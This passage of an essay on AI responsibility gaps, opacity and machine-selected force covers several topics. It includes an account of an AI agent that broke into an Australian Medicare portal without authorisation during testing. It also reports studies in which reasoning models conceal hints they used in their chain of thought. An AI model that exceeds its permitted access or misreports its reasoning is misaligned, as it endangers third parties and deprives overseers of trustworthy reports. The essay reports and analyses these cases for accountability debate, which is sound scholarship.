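Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commander or the weapon could be held responsible. As Oimann and Tollon summarise him, the weapon is competent enough that the people behind it are excused, but not competent enough to be blamed itself. He also held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias argued that society must either give up the machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for what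 they do.

Critics commonly argue that designers and users know more than is claimed. Suppose automated cars have one serious crash per 100,000 trips and a company plans a million trips. Nobody can predict which trips will end in a crash, but the company should expect about ten crashes. Its chance of having none is less than one in 20,000, so it can't claim afterwards that the crashes were a surprise. Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. Jannik Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, notes that someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain a decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

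Those who think there is a responsibility gap can answer that foreseeing crashes does not put the company at fault for them, since makers of ordinary cars foresee crashes too. If the company took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to say what anyone did wrong.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this answer but deny that it is cause for alarm. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, they admit that AI may create some gaps in blame but say that bridges and buildings do too. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took all reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from machines only if the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each individual as low as possible, so that a few people do not bear a high risk for the sake of everyone else's safety. Engineers must build to the strictest tolerance for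 failure that is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what Simpson and Müller need to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. The objection is fair while a technology is new, but it gives more reason to blame people than to conclude that there is a responsibility gap. If people release a machine where it can kill before anyone knows what care it requires, they put other people's lives at risk, and others can blame them for taking that risk even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident.

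Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say precisely when a gap occurs, which he thinks is much less clear than they suppose, and to explain why it would matter. The usual explanations are that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules for fighting a just war, and he finds neither convincing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps do have bad consequences, because people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

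The requirement of control and knowledge can also be disputed. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson held that being responsible consists in being someone towards whom people feel resentment and similar attitudes, whereas most people assume that others may resent someone because that person is responsible. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found that everyone who believed in the gap took the usual view, on which certain capacities make a person responsible whatever others feel. On Strawson's view, society can adapt its practices to new machines, so a gap need not arise. But practices can be mistaken. Small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults, and safety drivers would not become guilty because society got used to blaming them. Followers of Strawson usually answer that resentment must also be fitting, but to decide whether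 it is, they may need to ask what the driver could control.

The remaining claim, that there is no other candidate for blame, may be wrong because an organisation can be to blame when none of its members is, for example if it rewarded speed and gave nobody the job of checking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that blaming the organisation only moves the problem, since companies and bureaucracies were creating gaps in blame long before machines could learn. To get around this in law, Custers and colleagues propose that courts presume everyone involved in making, deploying and using a system is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. This would help victims get compensation, though its proponents concede that it might discourage innovation. It would not establish that any of those who paid deserved blame.

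The argument is strongest in the rare case where a machine causes grave harm even though everyone took reasonable care. It applies poorly to target lists, because nobody is killed until an officer approves an attack, and the officer can refuse.

### Gaps in explanation and duty

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can create four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. Two others concern "accountability", meaning a duty to explain oneself, so they are gaps in what Shoemaker calls answerability.

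| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain themselves to citizens | An agency whose private contractor will not disclose how its software works |
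| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | A manager who sincerely believes that side effects are not his concern |

These gaps have different causes. The doctor's problem is partly technical, because even the designers may not know how the system separates a positive diagnosis from a negative one. The public gap often has more to do with how governments organise their work. Officials who met citizens and decided their cases used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates those cases, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data, and citizens never meet them. This can happen even with simple software that does not use machine learning.

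Active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but fail to do so because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Punishing them afterwards would close the gap in blame but not the gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single remedy is enough, and suggest designing technology and institutions together for "meaningful human control". Eva Schmidt, in *That wasn’t me!*, looks to explanations of a system's output for a remedy.

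### When a human decides but the decision is not theirs

Zeiser goes further, claiming that a gap can open even when a human makes the final decision, nothing goes wrong and everyone knows whom to blame. His example is Susan, a recruiter who can offer a job to only one of many applicants. If she reads the applications herself, the decision is hers because she weighs team spirit against specialist skills, values a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses a program that ranks the applicants and recommends some, but she doesn't fully understand how it weighs their qualities.

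In a hypothetical example, the program scores experience and teamwork out of ten, and weights experience at 0.7 and teamwork at 0.3.

| Applicant | Experience | Teamwork | Program's score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Beth | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Susan values the two qualities equally and would have chosen Beth, but she follows the ranking and hires Ali. The program has made no factual error that she could have caught, and Ali may do the job well. But Ali was hired because the program gives experience more weight than Susan does.

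Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and the person deciding has not endorsed them. Even if Susan happens to share the program's values, she must have some insight into them for the decision to express her judgement. Zeiser considers three remedies. Developers could show users the program's values so that users can endorse or reject them, let users change the weights, or build programs that only describe and leave all valuing to people. He doubts that purely descriptive programs escape the problem altogether. Johnson's point about thresholds supports him, since even a program that only labels photographs needs a threshold.

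One may object that Susan was never free to apply her own values because she hires on behalf of a company, just as a judge applies statutes she might have voted against. But the judge has read the statute and can tell the defendant what it requires, whereas Susan cannot tell Beth that experience counted for more than twice as much as teamwork.

A person can also depend on a machine without being diminished by it. Emma Rooksby (2009) discusses "epistemic enslavement", a term from the philosophy of computing for reliance on an expert system that users are in no position to question. She argues that it is very common and does not automatically destroy anyone's intellectual or moral autonomy. A pilot who trusts an altimeter is still responsible for her landing. Susan might likewise say that she chose the program because the people it recommends tend to stay with the company, and that this choice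 expresses her judgement.

This defence partly succeeds. Susan's decision to rely on the program is hers, and others can ask her to justify it. It does not follow that the choice of Ali over Beth is hers in the same way. If Beth asks why she was not chosen, Susan can only explain why the company uses the program. In most hiring this loss may be tolerable, but it is greater when the person asking has been detained. An officer who orders an arrest with only a score to go on is fully accountable for it but has no other reason to give, so the gap that Zeiser describes would remain even if every argument for a gap in blame failed.

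### Gaps worth accepting

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or harms someone. For example, two patients with equal claims may need the last ventilator. People have coped by pretending that a right answer exists, by insisting that somebody take responsibility, or by delegating the choice. Each method has drawbacks, and a doctor who decides which patient will die may feel guilty for years. Danaher suggests that delegating to a machine can be a less harmful way of coping, because no human has to bear that burden.

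He does not recommend this in general, since delegation has drawbacks of its own. It also relieves people of less responsibility than it first appears to, because somebody still has to determine that the two patients' claims are equal and instruct the machine how to choose between them, and that person can be asked why. A coin would spare the doctor the choice just as well. If the machine does more than a coin by predicting which patient will live longer, its designers have decided that length of life matters, so the choice still involves human judgement.

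There is also a risk that an organisation will call a decision tragic merely because it finds the decision unpleasant. Arresting someone on weak evidence is not a choice between two equal claims, because the officer can usually investigate further. Danaher's argument therefore gives little support to selection systems, although a triage officer in a disaster could reasonably appeal to it.

### The Medicare portal

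A 2026 event in Australia offers a test of the gap argument because it involved a machine that did act on its own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Such an agent is a program that pursues a task through many steps that nobody has set in advance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings and left a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

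OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the public tip-off address of the agency that runs Medicare, where staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported a public apology on 29 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

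There is no sign that anyone told the agent to break in, and Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". In that respect, the event seems to fit Matthias's description. But the agent was running without the safeguards usual in public models, which OpenAI could control. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. If this monitoring was feasible in October, one can ask why OpenAI did not have it in place in June.

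It is less certain whether OpenAI could have foreseen the Medicare intrusion. In *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, Allison Grande (2026) reports on a lawsuit California filed in November, which alleges that a hack of the technology firm Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was "entirely foreseeable". That hack happened in July, after the Medicare intrusion, so it could not have served as a warning. It did make the next incident easier to foresee, and with each such event a developer can less plausibly say that it did not know what its agents might do.

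The intrusion is hard to attribute to anyone, since it expressed no person's judgement that accessing Medicare's files was acceptable. The four-week delay between documenting it and sending the email is easier to attribute to staff. Kwon told the committee that they had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The delay reveals what they considered important and what they overlooked, much as Anna's forgotten promise reveals something about her.

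OpenAI partly met the demand for answers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he admitted it should have told them much sooner. A person can give such an answer and others can assess it. In the reported answers, he explained the intrusion less fully, calling it accidental and "not super sophisticated" without saying much about why the precautions were missing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon answered on the company's behalf, as a manager may for an employee, and so took responsibility in Goetze's sense whether or not the decisions had been his own.

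Accountability was weaker, since OpenAI accepted blame, apologised, and began reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, but faced no sanction. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported Anthony Albanese's statement that an inquiry would examine whether the company could be criminally charged. In November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. It also reported that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, a reason that does not settle whether the law was broken. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, so even this limited accountability depended on the company's decision to report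 itself.

The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident and on 10 November published the review's 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government released neither the report nor its findings. Australians could therefore read what their government planned to do, but not what it thought had gone wrong. The government, not an AI system, caused this gap in public accountability. Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages became public only after a senator requested them.

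The recommendations include considering a mandatory time limit for reporting and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. As Edison describes it, the offence would apply to a company whose model causes harm after the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Prosecutors could secure a conviction without proving that anyone intended or predicted the particular intrusion, which would remove much of the excuse Matthias's argument depends on. They would still have to show what precautions were reasonable, and the government has not yet said how much a company must have known.

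## When opacity matters and when it does not

Under the offence Australia is considering, a court could convict a company without anyone explaining why its AI agent broke into the Medicare portal. Many people would find the same lack of explanation intolerable if a court were sending someone to prison on a program's advice. They would be objecting to opacity, which means that the people who use a system or are affected by it cannot find out why it gave its output.

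Opacity alone cannot distinguish AI that assists human judgement from AI that displaces human responsibility. A rescue drone's image detector can be as opaque as a classifier that marks people as probable fighters. Both may be neural networks, which compute a score from thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can interpret one by one. On Monviso, the detector's opacity hardly mattered because the rescuers could fly back and look.

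### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, an article about classifiers such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or a state may keep a program secret on purpose, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. A judge can order a company to disclose its program, and a defendant can hire an expert to read it, but even both steps together do not make a large neural network understandable.

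Some opacity has little to do with the program. Suppose a police force lists residents as "high risk" if they score 7 or more on a ten-point checklist. Anyone can read the checklist and add up the points, but nobody at the force can say who decided that "risk" means a new arrest rather than a conviction, or why the threshold is 7 rather than 8. Perhaps a contractor set it years ago for another city. Lowering it from 8 to 7 may have added hundreds of people to the list, none of whom had done anything new. A resident who asks why she is on it will get a correct account of the arithmetic but no reason for the choice that put her there. She needs a record of who chose the category and the threshold, and why, which opening up the model would not provide.

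### The argument from reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that people who base a decision on a machine's advice often cannot be responsible for that decision unless they have an explanation of the advice. They use "responsibility" to mean accountability. They consider systems that even experts cannot understand, and leave aside opacity caused by trade secrets.

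The argument starts from a case in which a hiring program ranks April, a Black applicant, last because of her race and gender. She should be able to blame somebody, and a manager who expects to be blamed will take more care. If the program decides alone, there may be a responsibility gap, especially if it is the least biased program anyone could have made. A human should therefore make the final decision, in this case Herbert, the personnel manager.

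But having a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone is directly responsible for the decision, because people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. A woman who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour knows that she is turning on a light but not that she is electrocuting anyone. Similarly, if Herbert has good grounds to trust the program, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. To be in a position to know that, he needs an explanation. If he learned that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted most against her, he might notice that the college is historically Black and start to ask questions.

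Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, while the program has left her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. If he and the program agree, its advice is pointless, and if they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, he cannot decide responsibly without knowing the program's reasons.

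The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because a second opinion can be useful even when it agrees with the first. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, Herbert and the program each judge suitability correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, so Herbert can reasonably stop looking for more evidence. But if the program only reprocesses the facts Herbert has already weighed, its errors are not independent of his, and its agreement may add almost nothing.

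Explanations may also fail to restore responsibility. They make Herbert blameworthy only for wrongs he could recognise from them. If the program marks April down for a hobby, and Herbert does not know that the hobby is more common among Black applicants, he still cannot recognise the wrong. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations make the knowledge condition easier to meet but do not guarantee that it is met. Herbert's employer could meanwhile point out that he saw and approved the program's reasons. That would make him easier to blame, and so a better moral crumple zone, even though the explanation had not improved his judgement.

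Baum and colleagues want explanations that give the main considerations on which the system relied, whether or not these are true. Someone may eat spinach because she thinks it is a good source of iron, and that is her reason even though she is wrong about the iron. So Herbert can learn from an explanation which considerations to check, but he still has to check them.

### Medicine and track records

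Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They had evidence that it worked, which a trial can provide without revealing the mechanism. Defenders of opaque diagnostic programs can ask for them to be judged by the same standard. If an opaque program finds more tumours than radiologists do, patients may die because a hospital insists on a less accurate one that its doctors can understand.

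A track record could also resolve Herbert's predicament. If the program had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the human and the program may have equally good records, and that for some tasks a record is hard to establish. Hiring is one such task, since a company seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

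Moor said that a computer's justifications matter more when it has no track record. Such records are usually missing in hiring but not in hospitals, where doctors can compare a program's diagnoses with tissue samples. Even then, a good record at one hospital may not hold at another with different patients or scanners. Someone who understands how the program works may be able to predict where it will fail, instead of having to wait for the failures to show up in its record. Opacity is therefore a drawback in medicine too, though patients may have good reason to accept it.

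### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where experienced players would not have, which shocked expert commentators. The program had calculated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game.

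In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it in military software too. Suppose a program advises a commander to send a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry. It may have calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that the tank can dislodge the defenders of a bridge before they finish digging in. The commander sees only the advice, which looks likely to get the crew killed. If she overrules it, she can defend her decision by accepted military standards, but she may give up a decisive advantage.

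Simpson concludes that if her army knows that the program's advice will achieve its objectives better and at less risk to its own personnel and civilians, she has a duty to comply. As long as she follows the guidance on using the program, responsibility rests mainly with the people and institutions that authorised it and regulate its use. She loses the praise for a victory as well as the blame for a defeat. Simpson also accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for a bad result, as he and Müller had argued about autonomous weapons.

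How much opacity matters depends largely on what the army knows. Simpson says the commander has only the program's general reliability to guide her, and this can mislead her about the advice she most needs to judge. Here is an invented record from 1,000 exercises.

| | Recommendations | Good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that officers expected | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Advice that surprised them | 100 | 48 | 48% |
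| All advice | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

A commander who relied on the 93% would follow surprising advice that is no better than a coin toss. An army can avoid this by recording surprising recommendations separately, without examining how the program works. But, as Simpson acknowledges, the real enemy does not take part in the exercises and will adapt once the fighting starts. AlphaGo could practise by playing against itself because the rules of Go do not change.

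Simpson also considers an objection from medicine, where a patient may reject a program's recommendation because she doesn't know the basis for it, even if her health suffers. He replies that this is her choice to make, whereas soldiers accepted a duty to obey and a high level of risk when they joined up. He concludes that a commander may not sacrifice their safety or the campaign for an explanation. This reply works for the tank crew but not for the town's residents, who never accepted such a duty or risk. The limits on risk that Simpson and Müller set would protect the residents on average, but none of them would get an explanation of why the program picked out their house or their son.

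### Testing the output

People can gain confidence in a program by examining how it works or by testing its outputs. An output is checkable if people can independently test whether it is true before it leads to anything irreversible. Some outputs are much easier to check than others.

| Output | Way to test it | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| This patch may be a hiker | Fly back and look | A few minutes of flight |
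| This scan shows a tumour | Take a tissue sample | A small procedure for the patient |
| This customer will not pay her bill | Give her the contract and wait | Perhaps an unpaid bill |
| This man will offend again | Release him and wait | Perhaps a crime against someone else |

The prediction about the man differs from the others because detaining him prevents anyone from testing it. If he commits no crime while he is in prison, no one can tell whether prison stopped him or he was never going to commit one. Releasing him does not settle the matter either. If the program gave him a 60% chance of offending and he does not offend, the estimate may still have been correct, since it left a 40% chance that he would not.

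Even a test on many people leaves the accuracy of such a program uncertain, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose the program gives 1,000 defendants a high score. Judges detain 800 and release the 200 who worry them least, and 60 of those 200 (30%) offend again. If all 1,000 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 800 had offended, to 86%, if all of them had. Researchers can narrow this range, for instance by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but only by making assumptions about the people whom no judge released.

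Human judges make predictions that are just as hard to check. A judge who thinks a man looks dangerous may guess worse than a program. But the man can ask her why she thinks so, and tell her that she has misread an old conviction or that he has since stopped drinking. When people cannot check a prediction, disputing the reasons for it may be their only protection, so opacity matters most when an output is uncheckable and the consequences are grave. A good deal of opacity may be acceptable when an output can be checked, provided that someone actually checks it.

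### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered an uncheckable prediction of this kind. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with data on a group of other people. Loomis scored high on all three scales.

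The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison. The judge still mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis said the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests, for mistakes, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

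The court also barred judges from using the scores to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any report that includes the scores must warn the judge that the weighting is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. Abrahamson agreed with the ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

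The ruling let Loomis check the inputs but not the output. He could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times, but not how much the arrests counted or whether they made him dangerous. The trial judge said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. If so, he could answer for the sentence himself, but it is hard to see what purpose the scores served. According to the Supreme Court, COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The judge had already considered that history, so the scores did not independently support his findings, and the same history may have counted twice.

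### A phone contract in Vienna

Nine years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further on explanations in a case with much lower stakes, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

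The explanation CK received apparently did not describe the decision that lost her the contract. The Viennese court that heard her case noted that the score she had received showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If CK learned, for example, that she would have passed with a different address, she could object that an address is weak evidence of whether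 she pays her bills.

A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Wisconsin, Northpointe's secrecy led only to a warning in the report. Both disputes were mainly about deliberate secrecy, which judges have the power to lift. The European right to such an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Its purpose is to let people contest a decision, and it does not guarantee that the prediction behind the decision is true.

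### Reasons written by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to offer what Baum and colleagues want, since they can produce reasons for their outputs in plain words. Many produce a chain of thought, a text that works through a problem before the answer. Baum and colleagues require an explanation to identify information that really contributed to the output, and they rule out confabulation. Researchers apply a similar standard to a chain of thought, calling it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

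One common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether a model that used the hint says so. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used the hint disclosed it in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The higher figures do not necessarily mean models have improved, since the two studies tested different models.

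Researchers can also test whether a stated reason affected a model's answer. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be more self-consistent, describes changing the factor that a model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model rates a defendant as high-risk and cites two missed court dates. If researchers delete the missed dates from his file, run the model again and get the same rating, the missed dates were probably not decisive.

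Some results are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at editing a text so that their own answer about it would change, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This suggests that larger models can better identify which parts of a text affect their answers, though a model might pass this test and still leave a hint out of its chain of thought. Young found that training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need its written steps for a long calculation but not for a quick rating of someone's file, so the reasons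 it gives for the rating could be among the least reliable.

Training can make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Other researchers train models to be faithful. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method optimises one proxy for faithfulness, and the gains may not carry over to other measures.

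An analyst who asks a language model why a man is on a list of probable fighters may get an accurate explanation or a plausible but made-up one, and she cannot tell which from the text alone. She can still check its factual claims. If the model mentions a call to a known fighter, she can look for it in the phone records. Finding it would show that the man made the call, but not that the call put him on the list, let alone that he is a fighter.

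## Why selecting people for force is different

Suppose the analyst could find out exactly why the man is on the list of probable fighters, and he really is a fighter. Opacity and error would no longer be grounds for complaint, but many people would still think it wrong to let a program pick him out for killing. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it would hold even when the machine produced the best possible results. The best-known objections of this kind concern autonomous weapons that operate with no human in the loop. Whether they also apply to a list that an officer approves depends on what the officer does with it.

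### A justification owed to the person

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "War and Massacre" (1972) that hostile treatment of a person must respond to something about that person, and that whoever inflicts it must be able to justify it to them, not only to the world at large. On this view, a soldier may shoot a machine gunner but may not shoot the gunner's children to distract him, even if that would save more lives. An argument against letting machines select people for force can start from this view.

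1. Anyone who deliberately uses force against a person owes them a justification that refers to something about them.
2. Only someone who has weighed the person's case can give that justification.
3. A program cannot weigh a case, and an officer who merely adopts its output has not weighed it either.
4. So people who use force on a program's selection wrong the person, even if the person was a legitimate target.

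The first premise raises a difficulty about statistics. If 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, a man who walks out has a 95% chance of being one. If a witness who is right 95 times in 100 says she saw a man fire a rocket, the odds are the same, but only the witness accuses someone of doing anything. A score from phone records is often more like the compound, because it shows that a man resembles fighters. Critics can rightly say that an innocent man dies in 5% of cases either way, but the man the witness accuses could at least deny firing the rocket, whereas nobody can deny resembling other people. The difference is one of degree, since a recorded call in which a man orders rockets is evidence about him in particular.

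The law professor Heller (2023) disputes the second premise in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, pointing out that people seldom weigh an individual's case in war. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers fire barrages to fill an area, or shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. Heller was answering the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had argued that users of autonomous weapons do not apply their intent to each attack because they do not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where or when. He thinks this argument would count against the torpedo too. A defender of the premise can reply that the submarines it targets belong to navies, so whoever launches the torpedo has already decided what sort of people it may kill. This reply does not cover a barrage that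 might hit a village, but the defender can say that such a barrage is also wrong.

Heller also rejects the third premise. In his view, an autonomous weapon only carries out rules, such as firing when a camera image matches a database with more than 95% probability, and the people who set the rules have decided to kill. But they have decided about a class of people rather than a particular person, just as a legislature decides which acts are crimes without trying the defendant.

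According to the philosopher Linda Eggert, weighing a case requires a person to perceive its moral features, reason about how they conflict, and care about getting the answer right. Some choices ought to be difficult, and they are not difficult for a machine. Eggert thinks this may be decisive in criminal sentencing and irrelevant in sorting recycling, and she leaves the cases in between open. Soldiers in a firefight do little weighing either, and Heller quotes Daniel Lim's remark that they hardly have the time or the emotional space for it. The argument is therefore stronger against target lists and arrest lists, where an officer at a desk could have weighed the case, than against weapons that replace soldiers under fire.

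### Force for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that whoever uses lethal force must act for the right reasons, and that machines cannot act for reasons at all. A man who hates an ethnic group might join a just war because it lets him kill its members. Even if he obeyed every order and shot only enemy fighters, most people would find something badly wrong with what he did, although a decent soldier would have shot the same people.

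The right reasons seem to matter, but not always decisively. A surgeon who operates only for money still heals her patients, and the hateful soldier may have a bad character without wronging the people he shoots. If he and another soldier were equally skilled, their commander should certainly send the other soldier. But if he were the more careful shot and would hit fewer bystanders, she might well send him.

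A bullet has no reasons either, and nobody objects to bullets on that ground. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, is "not totally inert", because its purpose is to discriminate between targets and do everything a soldier would do. Heller replies that this treats the weapon as a person, when the reasons that matter are those of the people who programmed and launched it. Even Sparrow, who argued against such weapons, accepts that a robot might be a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone, though no particular person. The argument applies only to a machine that is enough of an agent to need reasons but not enough of one to have them, and it is not obvious that any machine meets both conditions.

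It also assumes that machines must meet the standard for humans. But in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that it is sometimes permissible to program an autonomous system to do what would be wrong for a human in the same circumstances. If they are right, it could be wrong for a soldier to kill without the right reasons and still be permissible to deploy a machine that lacks them.

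We don't need to settle what the machine is when it supplies a target list, because an officer approves each name. His reason, to stop enemy fighters, may be a good one, but if he has only a score to go on, he has the same reason for every name. The objection to his reasons then becomes Nagel's, that he could not justify the attack to the person he attacks.

### Dignity and artillery

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that the decision to use force is so grave that a human being should make it afresh each time. He thought a machine "without morality or mortality" could not do that decision justice, even if it was more accurate than people. Heyns (2017) called "death by algorithm" a new case that challenges assumptions in ethics, law and religion. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, also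 objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points.

The argument is roughly that human beings have a worth that forbids treating them as objects, and that a process treats a person as an object if it registers only data about them and cannot grasp what their death would mean. On this view, killing someone by such a process violates their dignity, however accurate the process is.

Hardly anyone disputes that people have this worth, partly because the claim leaves open what counts as treating someone as an object. Susienka acknowledges in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that philosophers disagree about the source of dignity, but she makes the demand definite enough to check. She argues that respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of a grave decision, which means that a person who appreciates what is at stake for this particular life makes the decision and communicates it.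 She holds that something is lost when a program decides instead, even if human experts would have agreed with it. However, she writes mainly about judges, doctors and fellow citizens, who already have duties of care and usually have time to think. Soldiers have no such relationship with the enemy, so her account supports requiring a human decision about detention better than it supports requiring one in battle.

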